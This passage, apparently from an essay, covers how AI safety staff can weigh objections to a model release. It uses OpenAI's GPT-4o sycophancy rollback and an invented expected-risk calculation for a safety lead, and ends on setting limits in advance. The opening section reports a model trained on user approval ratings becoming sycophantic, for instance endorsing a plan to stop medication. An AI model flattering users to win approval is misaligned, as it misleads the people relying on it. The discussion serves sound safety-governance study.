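OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and hadn't named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

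The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' comments, but decided to launch since users liked it. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had used the model. The A/B test is also suspect because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added a training signal based on those same ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal had probably made the model more agreeable. If the training had taught the model to win approval, a test that measured approval was likely to miss the fault.

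The testers had noticed a real problem, but "slightly off" is a weak objection because it doesn't specify a harm, a standard or a remedy. OpenAI's account doesn't say that anyone recommended a delay. If a tester had written "it praised a plan to stop taking medication, and we should check how often it does this before launch", the objection would have been much harder to dismiss. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, an essay by someone whose team had built tests for this kind of behaviour, argues that OpenAI should already have been testing for sycophancy.

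OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a fault was people's judgement. Its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, although the company had other reasons by then.

### Why two cases give no error rate

Bard and GPT-4o are weak evidence that companies should listen to worried staff. Both cases are public because something went wrong or somebody talked to a reporter, and doubts about updates that turned out fine usually stay private.

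To know how much weight to give a warning, a company would have to know how often testers worry about sound updates as well as faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers say something feels off about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. A warning would then raise the chance of a serious fault from 5% to about 12%. That would justify a few more days of testing, but probably not cancelling the update. If testers said something felt off about only 3% of sound updates, a warning would raise the chance to about 58%, and launching on schedule would be reckless. We can't tell from the Bard and GPT-4o cases which of these two false-alarm rates is closer to the truth.

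Neither case is much evidence about rare disasters either. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days because millions of people were using it and the fault was easy to see. A model that helps one attacker in a million users might show no sign of trouble until the attack.

### The invented case in numbers

With so little evidence, a lead can at least check whether a plan makes sense on the lead's own assumptions. In the invented case, suppose the lead puts the chance that the release will cause serious harm at 10%, and the chief executive's reviewers put it at 2%. If neither side is clearly better placed to judge, the lead can average the two estimates and use 6%. All the numbers below are invented too.

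If the lead stays and implements the release well, good monitoring reduces the risk by 30%:

6% × 0.7 = 4.2%

If the lead appeals to the board, there is a 20% chance of winning the six-week delay. The repair would remove 80% of the risk, leaving 1.2%. If the appeal fails, the lead implements the release just as well as before, which leaves 4.2%:

(0.2 × 1.2%) + (0.8 × 4.2%) = 0.24% + 3.36% = 3.6%

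If the lead resigns, there is a 10% chance that the shock produces the same delay. Otherwise a less capable successor runs the monitoring and reduces the risk by only 10%, which leaves 5.4%:

(0.1 × 1.2%) + (0.9 × 5.4%) = 0.12% + 4.86% = 4.98%

On these figures the lead should appeal, and resigning is the worst choice. But two changes are enough to put resigning first. If the successor is as good as the lead, the risk after a resignation that fails to win a delay is 4.2% rather than 5.4%:

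(0.1 × 1.2%) + (0.9 × 4.2%) = 0.12% + 3.78% = 3.9%

And if the board almost always backs the chief executive, so that an appeal has only a 2% chance:

(0.02 × 1.2%) + (0.98 × 4.2%) = 0.024% + 4.116% = 4.14%

| Option | Original figures | Equally good successor | Appeal has a 2% chance | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Appeal, then implement | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.14% | 4.14% |
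| Resign | 4.98% | 3.9% | 4.98% | 3.9% |

The lead would rank the options the same way if the starting risk were 10% or 2% instead of 6%, because each option reduces the risk by a fixed proportion. Finding out who the successor would be and how the board has treated earlier appeals might therefore help the lead more than working out whose estimate is right.

The risk estimate does affect whether the delay is worth asking for. If the serious harm would cost $500 million, a delay that lowers the risk by 3 percentage points reduces the expected harm by $15 million. The reduction is $25 million at the lead's estimate of 10%, but only $5 million at the reviewers' 2%. If a six-week delay would cost $10 million, it is worthwhile on the lead's estimate but not on the reviewers', so they should expect to disagree about it even if they care equally about the public.

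Appealing beats implementing in every column because the calculation leaves out any harm from a failed appeal. In practice, a failed appeal might take up time the lead needs for the monitoring, or make the chief executive less cooperative. If the appeal has a 20% chance of success, the benefit of the monitoring could fall from 30% to about 18% and appealing would still come out ahead. If it has a 2% chance, a fall to 29% would cancel the advantage.

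The lead could also appeal first and resign if the appeal fails. If the successor is equally good and resigning still has a 10% chance of winning the delay, this gives 3.36%, lower than any figure in the table. With the weaker successor, it gives about 4.2%, no better than implementing from the start. Both figures are probably too low, because a board that has just rejected the lead's arguments is less likely to change its mind when the lead leaves.

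### What the sum leaves out

The biggest omission is later releases. If four more models follow, each with a 6% risk, a lead who cuts that risk by 30%, when a successor would cut it by only 10%, lowers it by an extra 1.2 percentage points each time, or nearly 5 in total. That is several times the gap between any two options in the table. But staying could teach the company to rely on last-minute rescues, and leaving could make the next safety lead's threats more believable.

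The sum counts only the harm from releasing the model. A delay also does harm, some of it to the public. A model that can help attackers break into a network may also help a hospital find the weakness in its own network first. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, delaying six weeks may add very little safety.

The calculation also leaves out the personal consequences for the employee. On the original figures, appealing reduces the risk by 0.6 points compared with implementing. Most people would accept an awkward month at work for that, but it is much harder to say that someone should risk their family's right to stay in the country.

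The sum also leaves out duties that hold whatever the outcome. Suppose the chief executive will let the lead run the monitoring only if the lead signs a system card containing the false claim that the safeguards passed. If the weaker successor would otherwise run it, signing would keep the risk at 4.2% instead of 5.4%, so a lead who went by the sum alone would sign. A lead who won't deceive the public has to rule out signing before doing the sum.

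People are also bad at estimating their own importance. The lead made up the figures of 30% for good monitoring and 10% for the successor's, and both make the lead seem more important. It would be sensible to ask a colleague to guess them independently.

### The facts that should move the choice

The lead should first consider what the company is asking them to do, because that can settle the matter. If the job is to run the monitoring, staying may protect people. If it is to make false statements to customers or regulators, the lead should refuse, and leave if the company won't assign other work.

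The lead should object more forcefully when the possible harm is more severe. A 6% chance that a chatbot gives embarrassing answers hardly justifies a letter to the board, but the same chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals justifies using every internal channel quickly.

When to press an objection depends partly on whether the release can be reversed. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day, so a tester who had objected to the update and lost could reasonably have watched the launch and pressed for a rollback at the first sign of trouble. If people can download the model, the lead has to act before the release, with whatever influence they have, because copies can't be recalled.

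A fair process gives the lead two reasons to accept the result. If qualified people without a stake in the launch read the test report, heard the lead out and explained their decision, they are more likely to be right. They have also treated the lead and the public with some respect, which makes the decision easier to accept even if it is wrong. If the chief executive skipped the test report and wouldn't give a reason, the lead should stay nearly as confident in the objection as before and take it higher.

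The choice between staying and leaving depends most on who the successor is likely to be. On the original figures, resigning leaves less risk than implementing if the successor would reduce the risk by more than about 24%. It leaves less risk than appealing only if the successor would reduce it by more than about 36%, which would require the successor to do better than the lead. A lead with a good deputy can therefore leave without much guilt, but should normally appeal first.

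These facts can favor different choices. A release might risk severe and irreversible harm but have been approved through a fair process, with nobody competent to replace the lead. The lead should then appeal quickly, and stay to run the monitoring if the board rejects the appeal. If the process was a sham, staying is harder to justify, and the lead should consider whether a regulator needs to know.

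### Setting limits before the dispute

All these judgements are harder to make well in the week of a launch, when the lead is tired, colleagues are waiting and each concession looks small, so making some of them in advance is safer.

Feynman found that NASA's standards for approving flights had gradually loosened, and the shuttle's engine blades are his clearest example. The original rule apparently required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to use the engine. NASA came to apply the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When some turbine blades cracked, it gave up the safety margin by setting the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest point at which inspectors had found cracks. Finally, it stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure unless the blade had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

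Feynman accepted that the last step might have been reasonable, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. Each change had an argument behind it, but NASA made the changes when it already had cracked blades and flights to launch, and nobody starting from scratch would have chosen the final rule.

A safety lead's personal limits can slip in the same way. Someone who would have refused in January to release a model with 8 failures in 100 may accept 4 in March, 6 in June and 8 in September. The remedy is to write the limits down while no launch depends on them. A lead might write:

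- I will appeal to the board if we release a model that misses our own safeguard limit.
- I won't sign a system card that leaves out a failed test.
- I will ask to leave the project if the company breaks two promised repair dates.
- I will drop my objection if a new test comes in at or below the limit.

Stating what would change the lead's mind matters as much as the other items on the list, because a lead who can't do so may have stopped looking at the evidence. Giving a trusted colleague a copy makes the list harder to forget. Telling the chief executive about it when no launch is near is fairer than waiting until two days before one, when it will sound like a threat.

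Fixed limits can be wrong, because the lead may have chosen a number with little evidence or a new kind of safeguard may make the old test irrelevant. A manager who knows the limits may also learn to stay just inside them. So the lead should be free to change a limit, but only for a reason that would have been convincing before anyone set the launch date, and only after explaining that reason to the colleague who has the copy.
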